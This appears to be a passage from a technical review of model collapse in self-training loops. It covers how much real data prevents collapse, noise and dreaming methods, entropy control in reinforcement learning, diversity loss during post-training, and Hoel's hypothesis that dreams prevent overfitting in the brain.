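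This is consistent with the accumulation result. Under accumulation, the error stays between 1 and 1.64 times its starting value, however many batches are added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe this as avoiding collapse because the error is bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues describe that kind of stagnation as collapse because more data no longer helps.

Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so text written by people can count as synthetic. Outside material with wrong or different answers can degrade a model just as its own output can, which is a reason for caution about using off-distribution data as a remedy. However, the main analysis assumes that real and synthetic data contain the same kinds of question and differ only in their answers, so it doesn't show that unusual questions do harm.

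In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions of the term. In some, collapse is a rise in error on real data, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. In others, it is a change in the model's distribution, such as the loss of rare cases, the loss of all variety, or the appearance of things that never occurred in the original data. In one, it is when extra data no longer brings the usual improvement.

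Two teams have interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. When Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator partly on its own output, its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer is not neutral here, since he and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both *Position* and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. But the definition of collapse does affect how to interpret the most famous experiment in the field. Schaeffer and colleagues read the 2023 preprint as showing that the perplexity of the OPT-125M models eventually settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. That counts as collapse if the word means producing text that the original model would almost never have produced,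 but not if it means unlimited growth in error.

When each generation re-estimates a bell curve from its predecessor's samples, the variance shrinks to zero, yet the curve's expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because variance is lost. In a typical run, the centre soon stops moving because the curve has become too narrow to move it far. The average over many runs keeps growing because of increasingly rare runs in which the curve happened to widen.

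*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging loops by a single run, because a developer of large language models trains one sequence of models and can't afford to train many and average over them. By this standard, the main problem for the bell curve is lost variety, and the runaway average matters much less.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is easy to avoid, because developers who train on web text don't delete all their old data each time, but that the loss of rare cases remains a serious threat. This seems right for pretraining, but it is less reassuring for fine-tuning and self-play, where a developer may well train each round only on the newest outputs.

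The accumulation bound also depends on assumptions about the model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. They showed that, under standard assumptions, a loop that keeps its original data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed cases that violate some of those assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even though the original data remains in the training set.

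### How the real share sets the speed

Fresh real data allows a loop to improve on its first model, and Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, calculated how fast. Each round adds new real examples and new output from the latest model to everything collected so far. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of each new batch. Suppose that, with real data alone, the model's distance from the true distribution would shrink as $n^{-p}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ is now the learning rate of the uncontaminated model. After $t$ rounds of the mixed loop, and ignoring a logarithmic factor when $p = \alpha$, the distance is at most a constant times

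$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

A rough calculation shows how a share ends up as an exponent. Suppose the distance after $t$ rounds is about $t^{-c}$. Earlier models were worse, so the average distance of all the models that contributed data is larger, about $t^{-c}/(1-c)$. Their output makes up a share $1-\alpha$ of the training set, and the rest is real, so the distance of the mixture from the truth is about

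$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c}\;t^{-c}$$

If the new model copies this mixture closely, its distance is the same as the mixture's, so the fraction must equal 1 and $c$ must equal $\alpha$. Bad early output stays in the archive, and a small share of real data takes a long time to dilute it.

For many simple estimates $p$ is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A share of real data above 50% preserves this rate. At 25%, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many rounds, and at 10% it takes 1,024 times as many. The theory sets no minimum share, because any fixed share above zero works eventually, but a small share may take longer than any developer will wait. These figures come from upper limits on the error, so a particular loop could do better, but in simulations of up to 2,000 rounds the observed rates broadly matched the predicted ones.

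The source of the real data also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data always comes from the same biased source, the loop converges on that source instead of the truth. If the developer gradually corrects the bias, the speed of the correction also limits the speed of the loop. For example, fresh jokes from one comedy club would keep a joke-teller up to date with that club, but it could still lack information about all the others.

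Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 125 million weights for 50 rounds. Each round used about a million tokens. Wikipedia articles supplied 0%, 10% or 100% of them, and the previous round's model generated the rest. With no real text, the variety of word sequences fell nearly to zero and performance on held-out articles steadily worsened. With 10% real text, or about 100,000 tokens per round, the model kept its variety and its performance continued to improve.

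This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish 10% as a threshold, because the team tested no share between 0% and 10%. They also didn't test a model trained on the 10% alone, so the synthetic text may have contributed nothing. They carried the weights forward each round instead of starting again. They acknowledge that the usual training objective for language models doesn't directly satisfy the assumptions of their theory. In earlier work, Martin Briesch and colleagues repeatedly added both new real text and model output to a language model's training data, and found that the output stayed largely coherent but became less diverse.

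### What one real data point can prevent

In a 2026 press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, King's College London reported that a much smaller amount, a single outside data point, might be enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". The research appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), is more careful and states that the effect depends on the details of the model and the outside data.

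Jangjoo and colleagues studied exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes coin flips and bell curves. Each round, the current model generates $M$ samples, the researchers add $m$ real data points, and the next model fits them all. With $m = 0$, maximum likelihood leads to a permanent loss of variety, as in other closed loops. With even one real point per round, the model can instead keep moving indefinitely. When $M$ is large, the long-run probability of finding it at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

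$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where $q$ is the real distribution and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number of synthetic samples, $M$, does not appear, so the protection remains even if they outnumber the real point a billion to one.

In this paper, "preventing collapse" means only that the parameters settle into a stable spread and never get stuck. The model can still be badly wrong. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, the formula gives a flat spread, so the model's long-run estimate of the chance of heads is as likely to be near 5% as near 50%. With ten real flips per round, its typical error is about 11 percentage points, and with a hundred it is about 3.5. In general, a loop with $m$ real flips per round is about as accurate as a single estimate from $2m + 1$ real flips with no synthetic data.

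The same amount of real data protects rare outcomes less well. Suppose the coin lands on its edge 1% of the time, and the model records only whether it did. With one real toss per round and very large synthetic batches, the formula implies that the model's estimate will be below one in 10,000 about 85% of the time. During those rounds, samples from the model will almost never include the outcome, although a real example will eventually bring it back. The estimate stops clustering near zero only at about 50 real tosses per round, when the real data contains the rare outcome every second round on average. A language model must cover many rare facts and phrasings, so one real sentence per round could protect few of them unless the model generalises very well.

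The choice of data point matters as well. If the developer adds the same heads flip every round, the loop will end at all heads. Jangjoo and colleagues successfully reused a single data point in one simulation, but that point described ten tiny magnets, two pointing up and eight down, so it contained both outcomes.

Besides outside data, the researchers examined a prior, which builds earlier beliefs about plausible parameters into the fit. The prior also prevented collapse in the magnet model, but it failed in a model of random counts, where the average count still sank to zero until the researchers added real data. According to Infobae's *Investigadores trabajan para evitar el acúmulo de alucinaciones de la IA* (2026), the team also found evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks next.

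### Making real data go further

Developers can also change how much each example counts in training. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes truncated cross-entropy, a method from the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. It gives less weight to predictions the model is already very confident about, so that less familiar material has more influence. Parker reports that models using this method could be trained on a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before they showed signs of collapse.

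That figure is hard to use without knowing the starting point. A loop that could previously tolerate 10% synthetic data would now tolerate 23%, while one that could tolerate 40% would tolerate 92%. The method also only delays collapse. In a toy example from *ForTIFAI* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, the re-estimated bell curve collapses more slowly without added noise in the estimates. It still collapses, because a better way of learning from the samples cannot recover information they no longer contain.

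Another option is to select whole documents. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) proposes keeping the training items that the model predicts least well, without identifying whether a person or a machine wrote them. In its experiments, this did at least as well as baselines that relied on human data. That would be useful on the web, where nobody can reliably label every page. However, the method could also select gibberish, such as a page of random letters, because the model would predict that poorly too.

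### Other models as the outside source

Another model's output is usually cheaper than new human writing, and the TinyStories experiment relied on it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories that kept the small models stable. Both are much larger than the small models, which had 9 million weights, so they count as an outside source. But the test stories came from the same collection, so the experiment shows that the loop stayed close to GPT's stories without testing whether those stories are a good sample of what people write.

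*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines this mathematically for networks of models that train on one another's output. Some models never change, so they act as stable sources. Others keep learning but receive nothing from any stable source, so their performance varies widely. Across a wide range of scenarios, a learning model collapses exactly when data from one of these learners without a stable source can reach it, directly or through other models. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output and does not collapse, because that other model receives data only from stable sources.

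By this analysis, the labels "human" and "synthetic" are a poor guide to which data is safe, and the data's history matters more. A developer who trains on text from another company's model would need to know what that model was trained on, and what the sources of that data were trained on. One loop with too little fresh data could harm models several steps away, even if those models were never trained on their own output.

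A stable source may still provide little new information. By the data processing inequality, a student that learns only from a fixed teacher cannot gain more information about the world than the teacher has. It therefore matters how much the two models differ. The joke-teller with four jokes and one clear favourite has an entropy of 0.24 bits. Pooling its output with that of a second model that tells the same four jokes adds no new jokes, but it raises the entropy to 1.14 bits if the models have different favourites and leaves it at 0.24 if they share one.

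The benefit may also be temporary, because each model is an outside source for the other only while they differ. If both train on the pool, they become copies of each other and form one closed loop with a larger batch. Models from different companies could provide each other with less new information than their number suggests, if their developers collected much the same web pages and therefore missed much the same things.

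*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) examines the case of several models, and its single-model experiments follow the OPT-125M design. Its main finding is that diversity across models reduces knowledge collapse. The paper connects this to the wider worry that relying on similar models will steadily narrow the range of ideas in society. It does not claim that diversity prevents collapse, however, and a varied group of models still needs some way to stay varied.

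### The unknown minimum

In their July 2026 survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues list open problems in rough order of leverage. The first is what they call "the exchange rate of grounding", or how much outside signal a loop needs for a given amount of self-generated training. They report that developers mix in outside signal ad hoc and that nobody has characterised the minimum rate that would sustain improvement.

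The existing results are hard to combine into such a rate because they measure different things. In the accumulation proof, one original batch is enough to limit the damage, even as its share shrinks toward zero. Wang's team finds that the share of real data in each round determines how fast the model learns. Jangjoo's team finds that the number of real points determines long-run accuracy, whatever their share. All three results also concern how well a loop can preserve or recover an existing distribution. A developer who wants a model to prove new theorems has a different goal, and the outside signal may then consist mostly of verdicts from a proof checker, which none of these formulas includes.

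## Adding randomness: temperature, noise and entropy bonuses

Randomness is much easier to get than fresh real data. A developer can add it to the inputs a model trains on, to the samples it learns from, or to the objective that determines which outputs become more likely. Randomness carries no information about the world, so it cannot replace real data, but it may slow the loss of variety.

### Noise on the inputs

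Researchers first used noise against overfitting, in ordinary training without a loop. Each time an example comes round, the developer adds a small random number to the input and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how this changes the function that a network learns. Let $y(x)$ be the fitted curve, $t$ the correct answer and $\eta^2$ the variance of the noise. If the noise is small, the average squared error at an input becomes approximately

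$$(y-t)^2 + \eta^2\left[(y')^2 + (y-t)\,y''\right]$$

where $y'$ is the slope and $y''$ is the rate at which the slope changes. With plenty of data, the best curve passes close to the average correct answer at each input. There, $y-t$ averages to almost zero and the last term drops out. This leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty of $\eta^2$ times the squared slope.

A curve that passes through ten noisy measurements usually has to swing steeply between them. The penalty increases the training loss for steep swings, so training settles on a smoother curve that should do better on an eleventh measurement. Bishop pointed out that a developer can also add the penalty directly, without noise. The benefit therefore comes from the smoothness, and adding noise is only one way to get it.

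Adding noise to examples does not bring back a lost case. A noisy copy stays close to the original example and keeps its answer, so if a joke has dropped out of the training set, noisy copies of the remaining jokes won't contain it. In a closed loop, the noise can also cause drift. Suppose each model fits a line through the origin to the previous model's answers, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the noise added to them has a variance of 0.1. The noise then acts as a penalty that divides the slope by 1.1 in every generation, so only 39% of it is left after ten. Bishop did not study loops, and his result concerns small changes to numerical inputs, whereas replacing one word with another is rarely a small change.

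### Dreaming Learning

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, use randomness against the sharpening that happens when a loop samples at a temperature below 1. At each training step, the model writes a batch of sequences at a temperature above 1 and trains on them alongside its usual data. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dream}}$$

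The first term measures how badly the model predicts the usual data, the second measures how badly it predicts its own high-temperature samples, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The "dreams" consist only of these samples, not of the replayed experience that some agents learn from.

A calculation with two outcomes shows how the second term puts a floor under small probabilities. Let $q$ be the rarer outcome's share of the data, $p$ its probability in the model, and $\tilde p$ its probability at the raised temperature. With exact learning, the model settles where

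$$p = \frac{q + \alpha\,\tilde p}{1+\alpha}$$

Raising the temperature increases small probabilities, by a factor that grows as $p$ approaches zero. With a temperature of 1.5 and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, which are among the paper's settings, an outcome that makes up 1% of the data settles at about 7.7%. If sharpening removes an outcome from the data entirely, it still settles at about 6% and the model keeps producing it, provided the model gave it some probability to begin with.

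The drawback in this calculation is that the 1% outcome becomes nearly eight times too common, and a wrong answer with the same starting probability would become more common by the same factor.

Benati and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial process with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They began with 20,000 observations. In each of 5,000 generations, a small network produced 5,000 more at a temperature of 0.7, and the team added these to the existing data. By the end, the original observations made up less than 0.1% of the data.

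The team treated the network's transition probabilities as a table and tracked the table's eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the size of the second measures how slowly the starting state's influence fades. If a process with two states switches 10% of the time, its second eigenvalue is 0.8, and about 11% of that influence remains after ten steps. If sharpening cuts the switching to 1%, the eigenvalue rises to 0.98 and about 82% remains. A floor on the probabilities prevents this, because when every entry in a table of $n$ states is at least $c$, the second eigenvalue cannot exceed $1-nc$, which is 0.9 for ten states and a floor of 1%.

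Without dreaming, the eigenvalues below the first climbed toward 1, so accumulating all the data did not stop the sharpening at a temperature of 0.7. With dreaming, those eigenvalues stayed level for all 5,000 generations. The long-run shares of the ten states also ended closer to the true ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence more than 100 times smaller than without dreaming.

However, the eigenvalues settled below their true values. The learned process moved among its states faster than the real one, and its dependence on the past faded too soon, as would be expected from the floor. The size of this bias depends on the dream temperature and $\alpha$, which would be hard for a developer to choose without knowing the true process.

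The second experiment used an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, trained on three novels by Agatha Christie and Anthony Trollope. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, its error on other novels grew about 90 times as fast per generation as at a temperature of 1, where accumulation alone was almost enough to prevent degradation. Adding dreams at a temperature of 3 kept the error level in both cases. Dreams also lowered the error before the loop began, so part of their benefit was probably ordinary protection against overfitting a small collection of text.

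In the third, the team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text and then on Wikipedia articles, and ran the loop for 15 generations at a temperature of 0.8. Perplexity on real articles reached about 1,960 without dreaming and about 980 with it. The gap opened around the fifth generation, and perplexity without dreaming then stayed about twice as high. Dreaming slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and a perplexity of 980 is still too high for the model to be of much use.

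The GPT-2 run used a much lower dream temperature, 1.1. Benati and colleagues were able to try only a few combinations of settings, mostly once each, and they don't know why GPT-2 behaved differently from the smaller models. Dreaming also roughly doubles the compute needed for generation at each step. The method looks most useful for offsetting low-temperature sampling, which a developer can also avoid by sampling at a temperature of 1.

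### Entropy control in reinforcement learning

The cause of the narrowing is harder to remove in reinforcement learning, because the reward is supposed to make some outputs more likely than others. Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured how quickly this reduces a model's entropy. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no measure to preserve variety. According to a blog summary, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

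Cui and colleagues fitted the performance $R$ and the entropy $H$ with one curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. With entropy measured in natural units instead of bits, $e^H$ is the effective number of options, like the joke-teller's effective number of jokes. Performance therefore rises linearly as this number falls, reaching a maximum of $b-a$ when one option is left.

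The cause is a correlation between what a model already prefers and what earns reward. If a small training step of size $\epsilon$ raises each output's probability in line with its advantage $A$, meaning how far its reward exceeds the average, then entropy changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\epsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log p,\,A\right)$$

Entropy falls when the more likely outputs score better, as they usually do in a trained model, and rises when a rare output scores well. In the geometry example, entropy would rise at first if diagrams made up 10% of attempts and worked better than algebra.

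An entropy bonus is the most direct remedy. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises the average reward plus $\beta H$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. A common alternative subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. With enough training, the two objectives lead to different distributions:

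$$p_{\text{bonus}}(y) \propto e^{R(y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{penalty}}(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The bonus is equivalent to a penalty whose reference model treats every possible string as equally likely. Suppose there are ten good jokes with a reward of 1 and a million nonsense strings with a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each joke then gets about 22,000 times the weight of a nonsense string, but there are so many nonsense strings that they make up 82% of the output. Replacing the bonus with a penalty would cut the nonsense to 0.04%, even if the reference model produced nonsense 90% of the time.

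However, the penalty also carries over the reference model's biases. If that model produces one joke 97 times as often as another that is equally good, the penalty preserves that ratio. The penalty can protect existing variety but can't undo earlier narrowing.

Neither entropy bonuses nor reference penalties are reliable in language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that a bonus with a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes such bonuses as highly sensitive to the coefficient. It omits the reference penalty because the penalty often has a negligible or harmful effect on reasoning tasks. Some developers adjust the bonus coefficient during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that does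 this to keep entropy above a threshold, such as the model's entropy before training.

A fixed reference model can also halt progress. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for having moved away comes to outweigh the reward. A method called ProRL deals with this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model. If each stage ran to its ideal end, $k$ stages would give

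$$p_k(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}$$

which is the result of one stage with a penalty only $1/k$ as strong. Each reset therefore allows more learning, but it weakens the hold of the original model's variety.

Clipping limits how far one round of training can move a probability. Many algorithms stop rewarding an increase once the new probability exceeds 1.2 times the old one. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100% because its limit would be 108%.

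The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. A token that starts at 1% probability and reaches the upper limit every round then needs 16 rounds to pass 50%, instead of 22. Loosening the lower limit as well would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that removing the upper limit raised entropy in maths training and removing the lower limit reduced it.

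The change kept entropy higher in the DAPO team's runs but improved accuracy only slightly. Adding it raised their 32-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 maths competition from 36% to 38%, while the complete recipe raised it from 30% to 50%. The largest single step, from 42% to 50%, came from leaving out problems on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, because the model learns nothing from them in this kind of training.

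Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their method Clip-Cov skips the update for a small fraction of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, reports that when entropy under ordinary training had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Across seven maths benchmarks, a model with 32 billion weights averaged 45.8 with ordinary training, 47.2 with a raised upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. For a model with 7 billion weights, the averages ranged from 38.6 to 40.6. Clip-Cov did worse than ordinary training on one benchmark at both sizes, so the page's claim of improvement on every benchmark is slightly too strong.

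### Higher entropy and rare words

Karpathy objected that raising entropy might make the model drift into rare words. When Patel asked about simple remedies such as a wider distribution, Karpathy guessed that they don't work as well in practice. He inferred this from the collapse of current models, which is weak evidence because laboratories with little reason to preserve diversity may not have tried very hard.

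The objection is sound for a plain entropy bonus. The bonus pulls the model toward a distribution in which every string is equally likely, and almost all strings are nonsense. The DAPO team also saw entropy and answer length grow together in a way they called "unhealthy". Their original loss gave every answer equal weight whatever its length, so each token in a very long answer counted for little. As a result, training did not effectively penalise the gibberish and repetition that long answers often contained. Giving every token equal weight made the growth healthier, though it added only one point of accuracy.

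The objection is less convincing for the targeted methods. If KL-Cov had kept entropy ten times as high by filling answers with rare words, its scores should have fallen, but they rose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training an agent, found that entropy fell slowly under Clip-Cov, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after several other approaches had failed. Accuracy on simple questions improved over the same period. At the setting used, Clip-Cov skipped the update for only about two tokens in 10,000. However, maths benchmarks are scored only on the final answer, so these results would not reveal odd wording in the working.

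*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several of these methods on models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of 500 maths problems with its single most likely answer.

Clip-Cov had the best average for the smaller model, but the larger model's accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The paper suggests the model had reached a state in which nearly every attempt failed, so the reward gave almost no signal for recovery. This supports Karpathy's view that control is difficult, though it isn't clearly the drift into rare words that he described.

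Researchers also haven't settled whether higher entropy gives a model new abilities. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the entropy its method preserves reflects genuine exploration. One way to check is to measure pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. In the tests for *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the larger model trained with DAPO had the best single-attempt accuracy, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov and a method called EP-GRPO solved more problems within 64 attempts (94.0% and 94.8%, against 92.6% for DAPO). Those gains amount to 7 and 11 more problems out of 500. They suggest that some methods preserve more useful alternatives, but the original model might also have solved those problems given enough attempts.

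### Where post-training loses variety

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning is usually its last stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much output diversity models lose at each stage. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released copies from every stage. Thirteen versions, each with 7 billion weights, wrote 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Their main measure was semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' meanings as a separate language model represents them.

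Two of the Olmo 3 lines, "Think" and "Instruct", went through the same three stages on different data. They were fine-tuned on example answers, then trained on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. Think models learn to write out their reasoning first, while Instruct models answer directly. A third line, "RL-Zero", went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

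| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both three-stage lines. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger drop in Think to its data, about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models. Instruct's examples came from more sources. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so broader data can partly reverse a loss. But the two lines finished at almost the same level, which suggests that broad data mainly delayed the narrowing. The comparison isn't controlled, because the lines also differ in starting point and answer format.

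The reinforcement learning stage of Think raised semantic diversity on most tasks, especially programming and summarisation, so rewards do not always narrow a model. The gain was small, though, and the same method reduced diversity in Instruct, where it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on a set of school maths problems. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already narrowed so much that training could only broaden it. The stage also had no reference penalty to keep the model close to its narrowed state. They did not test these two explanations separately.

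RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but was much less accurate than Think, scoring 50% to 61% on the school maths problems where Think scored 93%. Some of the loss of diversity is a loss of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop remained on one programming test, but 57% to 64% remained in maths and 83% in a test of following instructions. Think's correct answers to the school maths problems were so alike that taking a majority vote among 16 attempts improved its accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model.

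The study also shows that varied wording is a poor guide to the diversity of ideas. On creative writing prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A bonus for varied tokens could therefore reach its target while the stories become more alike in meaning.

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested the role of the data more directly. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on tic-tac-toe and three variants, games small enough for a program to find every best move. One training set gave a single best move for each position, and another gave all of them. Both covered the same positions and had the same number of examples.

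When trained on single moves, the model became more accurate but almost always chose the same move, even when others were just as good. Much of this narrowing was unnecessary, because the model could have had much higher entropy at the same accuracy. When trained on all the best moves, it kept much more variety. It was often less accurate when it answered directly, but reached competitive accuracy when it also learned to write out its reasoning.

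The result fits the usual fine-tuning objective, which is lowest when the model copies the proportions in its data. If a position has three equally good moves that appear equally often in the data, the ideal model chooses each a third of the time and has an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The ideal entropy is zero if only one of those moves appears.

### When the objective discards variety

Other objectives, such as self-distillation, do not copy the proportions in the data. One model acts as both teacher and student. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which is also given a correct solution, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step of the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, while a verifier gives a single result for the whole attempt.

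Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found that the feedback favours attempts that resemble the demonstration. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems by algebra and 40% by diagrams, and both methods always work. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reference penalty would ideally preserve the 60/40 split, because the rewards are equal. Now suppose that seeing a solution makes the teacher multiply the odds of that solution's method by 9. If the demonstrations are the student's own correct attempts, 60% of them use algebra. The student's odds of algebra then change by the average effect on a logarithmic scale:

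$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times 9^{\,0.6-0.4} \approx 2.33$$

Algebra's share rises to 70%. If the improved model supplies the next demonstrations and the process repeats, the share rises to 85% and then 96%, although algebra was never the better method.

In the calculation, outside demonstrations split evenly between algebra and diagrams solve this, as long as the teacher responds equally to both. But the teacher is the same model, with the same tendencies. If it multiplies the odds by 9 after an algebra solution and only by 3 after a diagram, which it handles less well, the balanced demonstrations still raise algebra's share to 72%.

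Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to find paths through small networks of named things. Each route ran through one category, such as birds or fruits, so the team could count how many different strategies the model used. Some routes to the target were shorter and therefore easier to find. In one test, the team broke some routes, so a model needed to have learned alternatives during training.

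Self-distilled models did well on ordinary problems but failed completely on this test. The team then replaced the students' own solutions with correct demonstrations from other models, in sets ranging from narrow to diverse. Every student did well on familiar problems but remained narrow, however diverse its demonstrations were. The experiment shows that a training objective can discard variety in the data. Varied human solutions might not fail in the same way, since the outside demonstrations all came from models trained from the same original model.

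Self-distillation had the same drawback on science questions, where the team used larger models. For Qwen3-8B, it raised average accuracy on a single attempt slightly, from 71.9% to 72.7%, but cut the share of questions solved within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.7%. For an Olmo 3 model, average single-attempt accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.1%, while the share solved within 16 attempts fell from 84.0% to 75.5%. Using three different demonstrations for each attempt did not help. In materials science, however, the Olmo model improved on both measures.

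The developers could not have detected the problem by measuring token entropy. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, yet solved fewer questions when given repeated attempts. In the path-finding task, a reward for diversity gave the model a wider range of strategies but left its token entropy about the same. The reward compared whole solutions and scored each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that used entirely different categories. It also improved results on the test with broken routes. The team could define the reward this precisely because every route had a labelled category, which proofs and essays lack.

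## Overfitting, sleep and dreams in people

Noise can stop a model from fitting a small sample too closely, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks dreams do something similar for the brain. Hoel (2020) set out this idea in *The Overfitted Brain*, which the journal *Patterns* published in 2021, and Patel later put it to Karpathy. Evidence from people links sleep to some kinds of learning, but there is much less evidence on whether dreams contribute.

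### The overfitted brain hypothesis

Hoel argues that an animal learns from a repetitive and biased sample of the world, because one day is much like the next. Its brain keeps learning from this sample all day, so it risks overfitting, or treating chance details of the sample as general patterns. For example, someone whose friend always wears the same red coat may come to rely on the coat to recognise the friend.

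Dreams differ from waking life in ways that resemble engineers' remedies for overfitting. They contain less detail than waking perception, much as dropout, a training method, deletes random parts of a network's input. They are also strange, with one person turning into another or a house into a spaceship. Hoel compares this to domain randomisation, in which developers train a model on deliberately distorted simulations so that it works better in the real world. Adult dreams also usually have a story. Hoel attributes this to random activity in the upper levels of the brain's hierarchy, which represent events and stories. The activity travels down to sensory areas and acts there like input from outside.

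A small calculation shows how missing detail can help. Suppose a learner recognises the friend by two clues, her face and her coat. Each has a value of 1, and the learner gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training days perfectly. Now delete each clue half the time, at random, and double it when it stays, so that its average value remains 1. The expected squared error becomes

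$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

Relying on the coat alone now gives an error of 1, while splitting the weight equally gives 0.5. Training therefore leads the learner to use both clues, so it still has the other one when the friend buys a new coat.

Hoel argues that this training has to happen offline because an animal that ignored half of what it saw while awake would be in danger. Sleep may have evolved for other kinds of maintenance and then provided an opportunity for this training. People forget most of their dreams, but Hoel argues that a dream can change the connections between neurons even if the dreamer can't recall it.

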